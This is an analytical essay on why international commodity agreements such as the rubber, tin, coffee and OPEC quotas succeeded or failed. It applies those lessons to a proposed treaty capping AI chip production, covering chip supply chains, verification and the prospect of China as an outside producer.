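Britain tried to restrict the world's rubber supply without the Dutch, whose East Indian colony (now Indonesia) grew about a quarter of it. In 1922 growers were producing about 400,000 tons a year and manufacturers were using about 300,000. A committee under Sir James Stevenson first concluded that no scheme could succeed unless the Dutch joined, and the Dutch refused. But British estates were close to bankruptcy and American investors were waiting to buy them cheaply, so the committee recommended going ahead without them. British-owned estates in the Dutch colony promised to keep to the same limits, which gave the scheme control of about 75 per cent of exports.

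The scheme began on 1 November 1922 in Malaya and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). An official survey for the governments of the British Empire, *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, explains the rules. Local committees assessed each estate's "standard production", and the estate could export a percentage of it, at first 60 per cent, at a low duty. A prohibitive duty applied to anything above that. If rubber averaged at least 15 pence a pound in London over a quarter, the percentage rose by 5 points for the next quarter, and at 18 pence it rose by 10. If the price fell below 12 pence, the percentage dropped to 55 and could then keep falling by 5 points a quarter. (These are old pence, 240 to the pound sterling.)

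The price averaged just under 15 pence in the first year, then weakened, partly because American manufacturers bought as little as they could. By the end of 1924 the quota was down to 50 per cent. In 1925 a new low-pressure tyre, which needed about 2 pounds more rubber than the old one, became popular. The quota could rise only in small steps, and the price went from 18 pence in January to 56 in December, according to the same survey. Britain allowed exports at full standard production from February 1926, and by June the price had fallen to 21 pence.

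The figures up to 1924 in this table come from Hansard's *Rubber exports*. The 1927 figures apply growth rates that the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, gave to Parliament.

| Year | Exports from Malaya (thousand tons) | Exports from the Dutch East Indies (thousand tons) | British territories' share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 151 | 71 | 69% |
| 1922 | 215 | 95 | 74% |
| 1923 | 195 | 123 | 62% |
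| 1924 | 180 | 152 | 59% |
| 1927 | about 243 | about 233 | 50–63% |

The last share is uncertain because two speakers in the same debate gave different figures (Hansard, 1928). Amery said Britain by then controlled only about half of production, while the Conservative member Sir Frank Nelson put the British share at 63 per cent. Amery may have counted only Malaya and Ceylon, where the limits were compulsory.

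He calculated that cutting world supply by 20 per cent had once required the restricted growers to cut their own output by about 30 per cent, and now required 40. This calculation assumes that producers outside the agreement do not respond to the price, but they did. Indonesian smallholders raised their output from 17,000 tons in 1922 to 100,000 in 1927, about three fifths of the growth in the Dutch colony's output.

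The scheme caused only part of that growth. A rubber tree takes five to six years to produce a commercial crop, and its yield keeps rising until it is 12 to 14 years old. Most of the rubber that reached the market by 1927 came from trees planted before the scheme began, and some of it would have arrived at any price. But the higher price made it worthwhile to tap the trees harder and hire people to do it. Purwanto's *The Economy of Indonesian Smallholder Rubber, 1890s-1940* also finds that smallholders planted more in response, with peaks in 1926 and 1929, although the Dutch authorities taxed their exports and urged them to grow food instead. Those trees would start producing only in the early 1930s.

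Growers who restricted output meanwhile became less competitive. Fixed costs of 3 pence a pound at full production doubled to 6 pence when an estate exported only half its capacity. Smuggling and bribery were hard to stop, and Ceylon's legislature was turning against the scheme. Manufacturers were also using more reclaimed rubber. Amery thought this was a serious threat, but Nelson cited a trade estimate that reclaimed rubber competed with new rubber only to the extent of about 15 per cent.

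In May 1927 Amery told Parliament that he saw no reason to expect long-run harm to British interests (Hansard, *Rubber output restriction*). Less than a year later, the government announced that all restrictions would end on 1 November 1928. The price fell from about 18 pence to 8 or 9 within months. Outside supply had grown almost sixfold under the scheme, and it hardly shrank when the price fell. Smallholders' exports declined by only 8 per cent in 1928, according to *Research Work on Rubber Cultivation in 1929*. Many hired workers left, but the owners and their families tapped the trees themselves.

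British investors did well for a time. The share of British rubber companies paying a dividend rose from 21 per cent in 1922 to 95 per cent in 1927, though the tyre boom accounts for part of the rise. If the aim was to help the estates survive a slump, the scheme succeeded but lasted about three years too long.

In 1934 the Dutch joined a new agreement that covered nearly all of the world's growers and banned new planting. Purwanto found that the agreement almost stopped the smallholders' expansion. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* counts this agreement as a failure too, because it did not stabilize the price, but it lasted until the Second World War.

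### Shale oil and the decision of 2014

Shale oil comes from dense rock that companies break open by pumping in water and sand at high pressure. American crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 8.8 million in 2014, and shale accounted for almost all of the increase. For most of the period from 2011 to 2014, oil cost around $100 a barrel. OPEC's restraint helped keep the price high, as did Chinese demand and lost output in Libya and Iran.

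By November 2014 the price of oil had fallen below $80 a barrel. Saudi Arabia sounded out Russia and Mexico about a joint cut, but neither agreed. On 27 November OPEC left its production target at 30 million barrels a day. The Saudi oil minister, Ali al-Naimi, argued that low-cost producers should not give up customers to high-cost ones.

The formula helps explain his position. Saudi Arabia produced about an eighth of the world's crude oil. If *e* was 0.3 and *g* was 0.1, it faced a demand elasticity of about 3.1 when cutting alone. A 10 per cent cut would have raised the price by about 3 per cent and lowered Saudi revenue by about 7 per cent. Saudi Arabia had already tried cutting output on behalf of other producers in the early 1980s.

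The price of oil fell below $30 in early 2016, and the number of American oil rigs fell by about 80 per cent from its 2014 peak. American output still rose until the spring of 2015, to about 9.6 million barrels a day, before declining to about 8.5 million in September 2016, only slightly below the 2014 average. Drilling contractors had lowered their charges, and companies had concentrated their drilling on their best rock.

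Saudi Arabia's refusal to cut production slowed American oil output for about two years, but output grew quickly again once OPEC began cutting together with Russia. Low prices reduce shale output faster than output from conventional wells, because a typical new shale well's output falls to a fifth of its peak within two years. But the oil and the expertise remain, so companies can drill again when the price recovers.

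### How fast shale responds now

In 2019 many analysts expected shale to limit price rises almost automatically. Axios' *The shale boom has become a check on the market's long-term volatility* (2019) describes a report that found small price increases led to a lot of new production.

Shale companies responded to low prices in 2025 mainly by planning to drill less. Nine of the twelve large producers in a Dallas Fed survey that June intended to drill fewer wells than they had planned at the start of the year, as JPT's *Dallas Fed Survey Oil Price Uncertainty and Water Woes Weigh on US* reports. American investment in oil and gas fell 11.8 per cent over the year, according to the Dallas Fed. But shale output was still 9.3 million barrels a day in December, with oil at about $59 a barrel.

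The war with Iran tested how American shale producers respond to a high price. In *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, Kilian and Patel (2026) found that between February and March 2026 the American oil price rose by about 42 per cent and shale output by 0.75 per cent, a supply elasticity of 0.02. They got the same figure when they compared March through May with the previous three months. Earlier studies had estimated 0.3 to 0.9. At an elasticity of 0.62, shale producers would have pumped another 2.4 million barrels a day in March alone.

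Part of that conflict comes from how the elasticity is defined. The 0.62 figure applies when the current price rises but the futures price (the price agreed now for later delivery) does not change. In March 2026 futures prices rose too, and Kilian and Patel calculate that the same study implies an elasticity of 0.12 in that case. Even at that elasticity, output would have risen by about 500,000 barrels a day, several times the actual increase.

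Shale companies could not have responded much faster. Preparation takes one or two months, and in a sample of 21,299 wells, the median time from the rig's arrival to the first oil was another 5.7 months. Companies also keep a stock of wells they have drilled but not finished. These typically take 1.4 months to finish once a crew arrives, but only about 2,400 were left in February 2026, and some of those were just in the normal queue for completion.

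With *g* at 0.02, OPEC+ has considerable power over a few months. At its 2025 share of 46 per cent and De Cannière's demand elasticity of 0.16, it would face an elasticity of about 0.37, so a 10 per cent cut would raise the price by about 27 per cent. (The UAE's exit has since lowered that share without anyone drilling a well.)

The war is weaker evidence of how shale producers would respond to a quota that lasted for years. At the end of March, oil for delivery in 2027 cost little more than the pre-war price of $67, so companies had little reason to start wells that would produce mainly after the spike. Members of a quota agreement want buyers and sellers to believe that the higher price will last, and that belief makes new wells worth drilling.

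### How long entry takes

Members can benefit from a cut until new supply arrives, but the delay can also hide the damage. Most of Vietnam's coffee, for example, reached the market after the quotas had ended. The times below are only roughly comparable because they start from different points. The shale figure is based on thousands of wells, while the others are typical times or single cases. None of the times includes the years it takes to build up an industry. A shale well is quick to drill in Texas because the crews, pipelines and suppliers are already there.

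| New source of supply | Measured from | Time to first output |
|---|---|---|
| Shale well | Hiring a rig | About 7 months |
| Memory chip fab | Start of construction | Under a year for Samsung's first DRAM plant (1983–84), typically two to four years for recent ones |
| Tin mine | Discovery | About 3 years at Pitinga in Brazil (1979–82) |
| Coffee tree | Planting | 3 to 5 years |
| Rubber tree | Planting | 5 to 6 years |
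| Diamond mine | Discovery | 7 years at Ekati in Canada (1991–98) |

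## What the cases share and where they differ

New supply weakened many of these agreements but did not end all of them. The table briefly answers the opening section's five questions for eleven cases. For fish, the last column covers changes in the stock instead of changes in demand.

| Case | Who could exceed the limit unseen? | Who could punish them? | Who stood outside? | Who paid for the restraint? | What happened when demand changed? |
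|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, 1982–2016 | Most members, by modest amounts | Saudi Arabia, by flooding the market | Mexico, North Sea producers, later American shale | Oil buyers and, until 1985, mainly Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia absorbed the slump, then stopped |
| OPEC+, since 2016 | Members such as Iraq, whose output is hard to estimate | Saudi Arabia, at a high cost to itself | American shale, and the UAE since 2026 | Oil buyers and members with spare capacity | A price war in 2020, then a record cut |
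| Tin, 1956–85 | Smugglers in member countries | The Tin Council, but only if governments exceeded quotas | Brazil, and Bolivia from 1982 | Tin users, member governments and finally lenders | The price floor stayed high and the money ran out |
| Coffee, 1962–89 | Traders with forged or misused certificates | Importers' customs officers | Few producers, but many buyers | Coffee drinkers in member countries | Members suspended quotas in booms but could not agree on new shares |
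| Sugar, 1977–84 | Few exporters had reason to, because quotas were loose | The Sugar Organization, by cutting later quotas | The European Community | Member exporters | The price rose far above the range, then fell below it |
| Rubber, 1922–28 | Smugglers | Colonial governments, through export duties | Dutch East Indies growers | British estates and tyre makers | The quota rose too slowly in the 1925 boom |
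| De Beers, 1930s–2000 | Producers selling outside their contracts | De Beers, by cutting prices or purchases | Canadian mines, and Argyle from 1996 | De Beers and jewellery buyers | De Beers stored stones in slumps |
| Kimberley Process, since 2003 | Smugglers who obtain genuine certificates | Participants, if they all agree | Hardly any diamond-trading country | Mainly miners under embargo | Little, because the scheme limits no output |
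| Bluefin tuna, since the 1990s | Fishing boats and farms, especially before 2008 | Importers, mainly Japan | Few fishing countries | Fishing fleets | Members cut quotas late, and the stock recovered |
| Mackerel | Governments exceeded the advice openly | Port states, mainly against Russian boats | The EU and Russia, in the 2025 deal | No one consistently | Old shares no longer matched where the fish were |
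| Memory chips, 1986–91 | Few large makers, once MITI collected their data | MITI and the American government | South Korean and American makers | Chip buyers | Prices soared in the 1988 boom |

### What ended the agreements

Growth in outside supply did the most damage. It was the main reason Britain stopped restricting rubber and De Beers gave up its single selling channel. It also made the tin price harder to defend, and subsidized European exports undermined the sugar quotas.

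The loss of a paying or enforcing power comes second, although outside supply often caused it. Saudi Arabia in 1985 and De Beers in 2000 stopped supporting the price because other producers had made it too expensive. But the United States stopped supporting the coffee quotas while nearly all producers still belonged to the agreement, and it dropped the price floors for memory chips because its own computer makers objected. An agreement that depends on one government can therefore end for reasons that have little to do with the producers.

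The third most important factor was a price target that demand no longer supported. It was decisive in tin, and the sugar exporters made a similar mistake when they raised their price range during a boom. Outdated quota shares did comparable harm in coffee and mackerel. In all these cases, the terms no longer fitted the market, and the countries that benefited from them could block a change or refuse a new deal.

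Overproduction ranks last among the causes of collapse, though it was very common. OPEC exceeded its quotas almost constantly for decades and survived. Overproduction did the most harm when a single member cut its own output to offset it, as Saudi Arabia did before 1985. Bluefin tuna doesn't fit this ranking, because hidden catches were the main threat to the stock and no outside producer was to blame.

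### A century of commodity agreements

Eleven cases are too few to settle the order, so studies of many agreements are useful. *International Commodity Agreements and Cartels* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2025) reviews attempts to manage supply since the early twentieth century. Some met their objectives, but all except OPEC ended or collapsed, and prices often became more volatile as a result.

The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025), which draws on their work, lists 29 agreements outside oil, 22 of which began before the end of the Second World War. It counts five of the early ones as having achieved their aims. American copper exporters sold off the surplus left by the First World War and disbanded their association in 1924. The Bandoeng Pool did the same for tin. Britain's purchases of wool from Australia, New Zealand and South Africa kept prices stable in both world wars,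 and an alliance of aluminium companies steadied the price from 1931 to 1939. Agreements for copper, timber and beef were also working when the Second World War stopped them. All seven postwar agreements collapsed.

The copper and tin schemes only had to sell off a one-time surplus left over from a war, so their members could stop once it was gone. This took four to six years, roughly the time a new rubber tree takes to start producing, which left outsiders little time to respond.

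The later agreements lasted longer than the early ones, even though they failed. By the World Bank's dates, the median length was six years for the early group and 22 for the later one, although war cut several early agreements short and the sugar agreements had gaps. Most early agreements included only producers, while the later ones also included buyers. *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2026) contrasts the failure of agreements between producers and buyers with the endurance of OPEC, whose members are all producers. But the lengths in the World Bank's list do not support a general rule that agreements last longer without buyers.

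The World Bank's short accounts mention growing outside production as a problem for at least nine of the 29 agreements, and poor compliance or monitoring for only two. This supports ranking outside supply first and overproduction last. The count is rough, and one of the nine cases, Vietnam and the coffee quotas, is doubtful.

### How long company cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow also ranked new producers above cheating as a threat to company cartels. The cartels in their survey lasted about five years on average, but few were close to that average. Many broke up in less than a year, while others lasted five to ten years and some lasted decades.

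International cartels lasted an average of 5.3 years in Eckbo's sample of 52, 7.3 years in Griffin's sample of 54, and 8.3 years in Suslow's sample of 71 from before the Second World War. Cartels whose members cannot work together probably fail early, so one that survives its first few years may have a better chance of lasting than these averages suggest.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) is a statistical study of which international cartels broke up. Cartels with an agreed plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own, without action by competition authorities. This casts doubt on Green and Porter's idea that repeated price wars can sustain an agreement, though it does not prove that punishment destroys cartels, because a failing cartel has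 more cheating to punish.

They also found that changes in individual companies' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, while changes in market interest rates did not. This fits the opening section's example, in which a government that may soon lose office has more reason to cheat than its borrowing costs suggest.

These findings may not hold for undiscovered cartels. Most estimates collected in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share of cartels uncovered since the Second World War at between 10 and 33 per cent. Missing cases are less of a problem in studies of commodity agreements because governments usually announce them.

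### Texas and the power to enforce a quota

According to *The rise and collapse of international supply management*, the most successful agreements had a legal mandate to enforce limits on production. Oil rationing in Texas is an example. Early American oil producers and refiners had no such mandate. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* lists five schemes they tried between 1861 and 1873, four of which failed because participants did not comply or the organizers could not enforce the terms.

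In 1930 drillers found a huge oil field in East Texas. Many owners had wells on the same field, and oil that one left in the ground could flow to a neighbour's well, so each had a reason to pump quickly. The average American price fell from about $1.20 a barrel in 1930 to 65 cents in 1931. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil industry, responded by limiting how much each well could produce. Many producers ignored the limits and sent the excess, known as "hot oil", to other states, where Texas had no authority.

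In 1933, Congress allowed the president to ban such shipments. The Supreme Court struck that law down in January 1935, and the next month Congress banned them directly in the Connally Hot Oil Act. Federal officials could now supplement Texas's enforcement at the wells by requiring a certificate for each shipment and seizing illegal oil, and offenders risked up to six months in prison.

The price was back to about $1 in 1934 and stayed between roughly 95 cents and $1.20 until 1940. The recovery came before the new law, so the law cannot explain it, but it may have helped the price hold. From 1935 an interstate body coordinated quotas in states that produced 80 per cent of American oil. The World Bank finds that between 1960 and 1972 the price of oil was among the least volatile of all traded industrial commodities. The large multinational oil companies were also restraining output in those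 years, so the Texas quotas were only part of the reason.

Even this system needed protection from foreign oil. The federal government restricted oil imports from 1959, according to the World Bank's *A century and a half of oil supply management*. By the early 1970s, American wells had little surplus capacity to hold back, and the quotas no longer served a purpose.

Legal enforcement therefore restrained overproduction by members much better than it restrained production by outsiders. Tea exporters similarly enforced their quotas effectively through the London auction from 1933, but China and Japan, which had not joined, grew more tea. Venezuela wanted OPEC to copy the Texas system in 1960, but OPEC had no federal government above its members to stop illegal shipments.

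The World Economic Forum's *What can history tell us about cartels in commodity markets?* (2015) explains OPEC's survival by its flexibility. OPEC has no legal clause on how to intervene, so it can adapt or do nothing for years. This explanation can be consistent with the finding about legal power, because a quota can be strict about what each producer may do and flexible about the total. In Texas, the commission could enforce each well's limit and also change the limits when demand changed. The tin agreement had a price floor that was hard to lower and little power over smugglers.

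### How much the record can prove

The sugar, tin and coffee agreements that failed in the 1980s all had to cope with the end of the 1970s commodity boom. *International commodity control* (Gilbert, 1995) also argues that the tin collapse made producers less willing to fix the problems of other agreements and consumer governments more suspicious of those agreements. Three collapses in five years are therefore weaker evidence against quotas than three unrelated failures would be.

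States' good record of complying with treaties can also be misleading. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required states to act very differently than they would have without it. Members usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement.

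In the example of the four producers, each makes 20 units without an agreement. All four would comply with a quota of 20 each, but it would change nothing. A quota of 18 raises the price from 40 to 48 and each producer's profit from 400 to 504. A producer that cheats can earn 529, only 25 more, so the quota holds if the discount factor is at least 0.19. The quota of 12.5 raises the price to 70 but holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.61.

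Some quotas were too loose to test whether members would hold back production. In 1982, sugar exporters' quotas were about a third higher than what they could sell, and in 2025 many OPEC+ members could not have produced enough to reach theirs. An agreement that lasts a long time doesn't prove restraint either, because members may stay for the prestige that Colgan describes in *Emperor Has No Clothes*.

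Researchers therefore need to estimate what members would have produced without the agreement, as Igami did for coffee and Colgan tried to do for OPEC.

### Raising a price, steadying it or limiting output

Whether an agreement succeeded also depends on its aim. To raise a price, members only need to produce less in total than they otherwise would. They can gain even if some of them cheat, and several profitable years may make an agreement worthwhile even if it later collapses.

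*The rise and collapse of international supply management* compares average inflation-adjusted prices in the three years before each agreement ended with those in the three years after. Prices fell by about half for sugar, tin and both main types of coffee, did not change for rubber, and rose for cocoa and wheat. The falls suggest that some agreements had raised prices, but the comparison cannot separate the agreements' effect from other changes in the market. By 1984 the sugar quotas were hardly restraining anyone, so their end cannot explain most of the fall in sugar prices. Wheat prices rose because the 1970s commodity boom began soon after the agreement ended.

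Steadying a price is harder, because members have to prevent sharp rises as well as falls. The *Commodity Markets Outlook* compares price swings in years with and without agreements. Swings were smaller under the tin and wheat agreements, larger under the sugar agreement and about the same for coffee, cocoa and rubber. Even the two better results are uncertain, because American stockpile sales did much to steady tin and the wheat agreement ended just before the boom of the 1970s.

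A buffer stock can also discourage traders from storing the commodity themselves. Gilbert's chapter in Prakash explains that a fund that promises to buy at a fixed floor takes over purchases traders would otherwise have made. If the market is weak enough, the fund can end up holding the entire surplus, as happened with tin.

Keeping total output below a safe limit is the hardest goal to enforce, because every unit counts, whoever produces it. Suppose the world would produce 100 units without an agreement, 80 of them from members, and the safe limit is 80. The members agree to produce only 60. If they exceed their quotas by 5 per cent and outsiders raise their output from 20 units to 22, the total is 85, which is 6 per cent above the safe limit. A cartel with the same target would still have achieved three quarters of the reduction it wanted, and probably most of the price rise.

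Negotiators could allow for this by setting the members' quotas at about 55 units instead of 60. That would work only if they could predict the overproduction and outside supply fairly well. The tighter quota would also raise the price further, which would encourage more of both.

An occasional failure matters less when the damage is reversible. Bluefin tuna recovered from years of excessive catches. If a single year above the limit could do permanent harm, later compliance would not make up for it.

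## How AI chip production differs from oil, tin and coffee

The proposed cap on AI chip production is meant to keep total output below a safe level, as fishing quotas are meant to do with the catch, not to influence the price. Companies need thousands of these chips to develop a leading AI model, so a limit on chips would slow the development of more powerful models.

### What researchers have proposed

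The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The plan is a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips.

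The draft treaty would also let an executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, limit the world's yearly output of AI chips if both members agreed. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand a little, but it would stop a country from building up so many chips or fabs that it could leave the treaty and quickly develop superintelligence. If tracking new chips proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban their production altogether.

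Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list a maximum number of chips per fab among the things inspectors could check. They also outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which their ratings suggest would be easier to verify than a cap. They see no technological obstacle to confirming that a fab has shut down, because satellites and electricity meters would show it, but they think fab inspections would need significant work before they could be used.

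*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two. One is the draft treaty. The other, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), uses the chemical weapons treaty as a model for tracking chips and the machines that make them.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have backed a cap on AI chip production. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not exist. American export controls restrict who may buy AI chips but don't limit how many manufacturers may make.

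### How an AI chip is made

Chip makers start with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. A fab uses these and other machines to make logic wafers, which it cuts into the dies that do the calculations. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that supply data to the processor quickly. In the last main step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The fab finishes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before it ships.

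Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The shares below are its estimates for 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Not estimated |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of output | About 12% |
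| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90%, falling to 80–85% as capacity grew |

Counts of sites are less exact than counts of firms. Scher and colleagues thought that in 2025 only two or three plants could run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to a handful of fabs and packaging plants worldwide. Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens, but they seem to include more kinds of advanced fab.

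### Few factories, but shared ones

The clearest advantage a chip cap would have over the commodity agreements is that chip production is concentrated in fewer places. OPEC's sources have to estimate output by tracking tankers from more than a dozen countries, and nobody could count the farms that grew coffee. Inspectors could be stationed at every advanced packaging plant in the world. They could also record each chip's serial number, as the draft treaty requires for chips in large clusters, which is impossible with barrels of identical oil. A register of chips could therefore work better than the coffee certificates, which smugglers reused for other beans.

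One complication is that TSMC is in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

A fab's capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips it makes, because the same production lines also serve phones and personal computers. In 2025, moving about a seventh of the advanced wafers used for other products to AI chips would have doubled the logic supply of the four big designers. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the phone wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest chips, The Decoder reports. This reserve is shrinking, as AI products account for just under 60 per cent of that process in 2026 and, SemiAnalysis projects, will account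 for 86 per cent in 2027.

Quotas on fish and crude oil face a milder version of the same problem when boats catch several species together or producers blend condensate into their crude. Chip inspectors would have an easier job because an AI chip's large stacks of memory and specialized circuits distinguish it from a phone chip, as Scher and colleagues point out. Inspectors would therefore do better to count finished chips, or the memory and packaging that go almost entirely into AI, than to count logic wafers.

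A cap that relied on counting high-bandwidth memory would encourage chip designers to use other types of memory. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, already supplements its supply with slower types, according to Epoch AI. Fabs that make ordinary memory could also switch to making high-bandwidth memory if they had the technology.

### Slow entry and a determined outsider

A shale company can bring new oil to market in about seven months. A country that wanted to make AI chips without outside help would have to develop its own lithography machines, fabs, memory and packaging. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each item nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for leading AI chips infeasible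 today because it would be too large and complex to hide.

China has been openly trying to build such an industry for years, and American export controls have given it a stronger reason to do so. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. It also cites a forecast by another firm, TrendForce, that China's shipments of high-end AI chips would reach 5 million in 2026, up 83 per cent.

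These unit counts make China look closer to the leaders than it is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips for 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates about 4 per cent for 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. IDC's figures imply that companies other than Nvidia shipped about 1.3 million AI chips in China in the first half of the year. If all of these were Chinese and as powerful as Huawei's, China's total would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

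Memory is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei processor takes about eight months from wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for a similar one at TSMC. Huawei's chairman said the company could not even meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

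China therefore starts from a much weaker position than Brazil did in tin. But it resembles the European Community in sugar, because its government wants the industry for reasons other than profit and would probably keep expanding it at almost any price. High prices also help China expand. The Chinese memory maker CXMT lost money for years but made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and raised another 66.6 billion by selling shares in July, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. A cap that China did not join would raise prices further and help pay for Chinese fabs, much as high memory prices helped South Korean companies after 1986.

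The draft treaty avoids the problem of an outside producer by making China a founding member with a veto, but a dispute over baselines would take its place. Shares based on past output would leave China with a few per cent of the world's computing power. Equal shares would require the United States to give up most of its lead, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their clause on the cap has no formula for dividing the total. If governments expected past output to count, they would have a reason to build fabs quickly before the talks, just as sugar exporters shipped as much as they could before 1978.

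### Chips accumulate

Oil produced above quota is soon burned, but an AI chip works for several years. About 20.2 million leading AI chips already exist, according to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and a production cap would not remove any of them. If chips last five years, keeping that number constant would take about 4 million new ones a year.

Overproduction would also accumulate. Suppose members agreed on 4 million chips a year and secretly made 2 per cent more, or 80,000. In oil, a 2 per cent error would be smaller than the differences between the estimates from OPEC's own sources. After five years there would be 400,000 hidden chips, enough for forty data centres of about 10,000 chips each, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on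 their share of the total.

Chips would be hard to find once they had left the factory. Epoch AI's search of permits, company documents and satellite images located data centres that hold only 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, though it concentrated on large sites. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips through the narrow supply chain instead of trying to find secret data centres. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so a run could be split among small hidden ones.

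The long life of chips also has advantages for a cap. Inspectors who found an illegal stock could switch it off or destroy it, whereas burned oil can't be recovered. Owners could also keep using their existing chips when a cap began, so shortages would develop more slowly than in a market where buyers need new supplies every month.

### Each generation does more

AI chips keep improving, whereas a tonne of tin in 1985 was the same as a tonne in 1956, even if steelmakers had learned to use less of it for the same purpose. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's H200, released in late 2023, at 4 quadrillion operations per second in a common 8-bit number format, and the R200, due in late 2026, at 17.5 quadrillion. The comparison is rough because chip makers count operations in different ways, but it suggests growth of about 64 per cent a year. If the number of chips in use stayed the same and owners steadily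 replaced old ones, the world's computing power would eventually grow at that rate too.

Huawei also plans a new generation of chips every year from 2027 to 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026).

A cap would therefore have to limit computing power instead of the number of chips. The draft treaty already measures clusters in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so negotiators could measure production the same way. They would then have to test new designs, and companies would argue over the conversion to H100 units because a chip's performance depends on the task. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them.

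Software is a harder problem, and none of the commodity agreements had to control what buyers learned to do with the product. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If that continued, a fixed amount of computing power could do about 80 times as much after four years. At that rate, a limit on hardware alone could not hold for long, so the draft treaty also restricts research into AI algorithms.

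### Demand keeps rising

The tin and sugar agreements failed in falling markets, while a chip cap would have to hold in a booming one. The four big American chip designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026), a consultancy's newsletter, forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. An industry body forecasts that world sales of all chips will rise by 90 per cent in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026). Much of that increase comes from soaring memory prices, so the number of chips is growing more slowly than sales revenue.

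If a cap stayed fixed while demand grew, the reward for breaking it would increase each year. In the four-producer example, suppose demand rises until the price is 220 minus total output, and the quota stays at 12.5 units each. A producer that keeps to its quota triples its profit to 1,875, but one that cheats can make 81.25 units and earn about 6,600. The quota then holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.95, up from 0.61. This calculation assumes that demand stays at the higher level. If producers expected it to keep growing, later profits would matter more, but the gain from cheating later would also be larger.

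For now, chip makers could not expand that quickly. Epoch AI reports that all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out and that the shortage should last through 2027. A cap close to current output would therefore leave almost no spare capacity for cheating. But more capacity is coming. ASML (2026) sold 86 new lithography machines of all types in the second quarter, up from 67 in the first. A cap that began after those machines were running would leave more fabs idle, which a government could use to break the agreement.

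### Who would profit from scarcity

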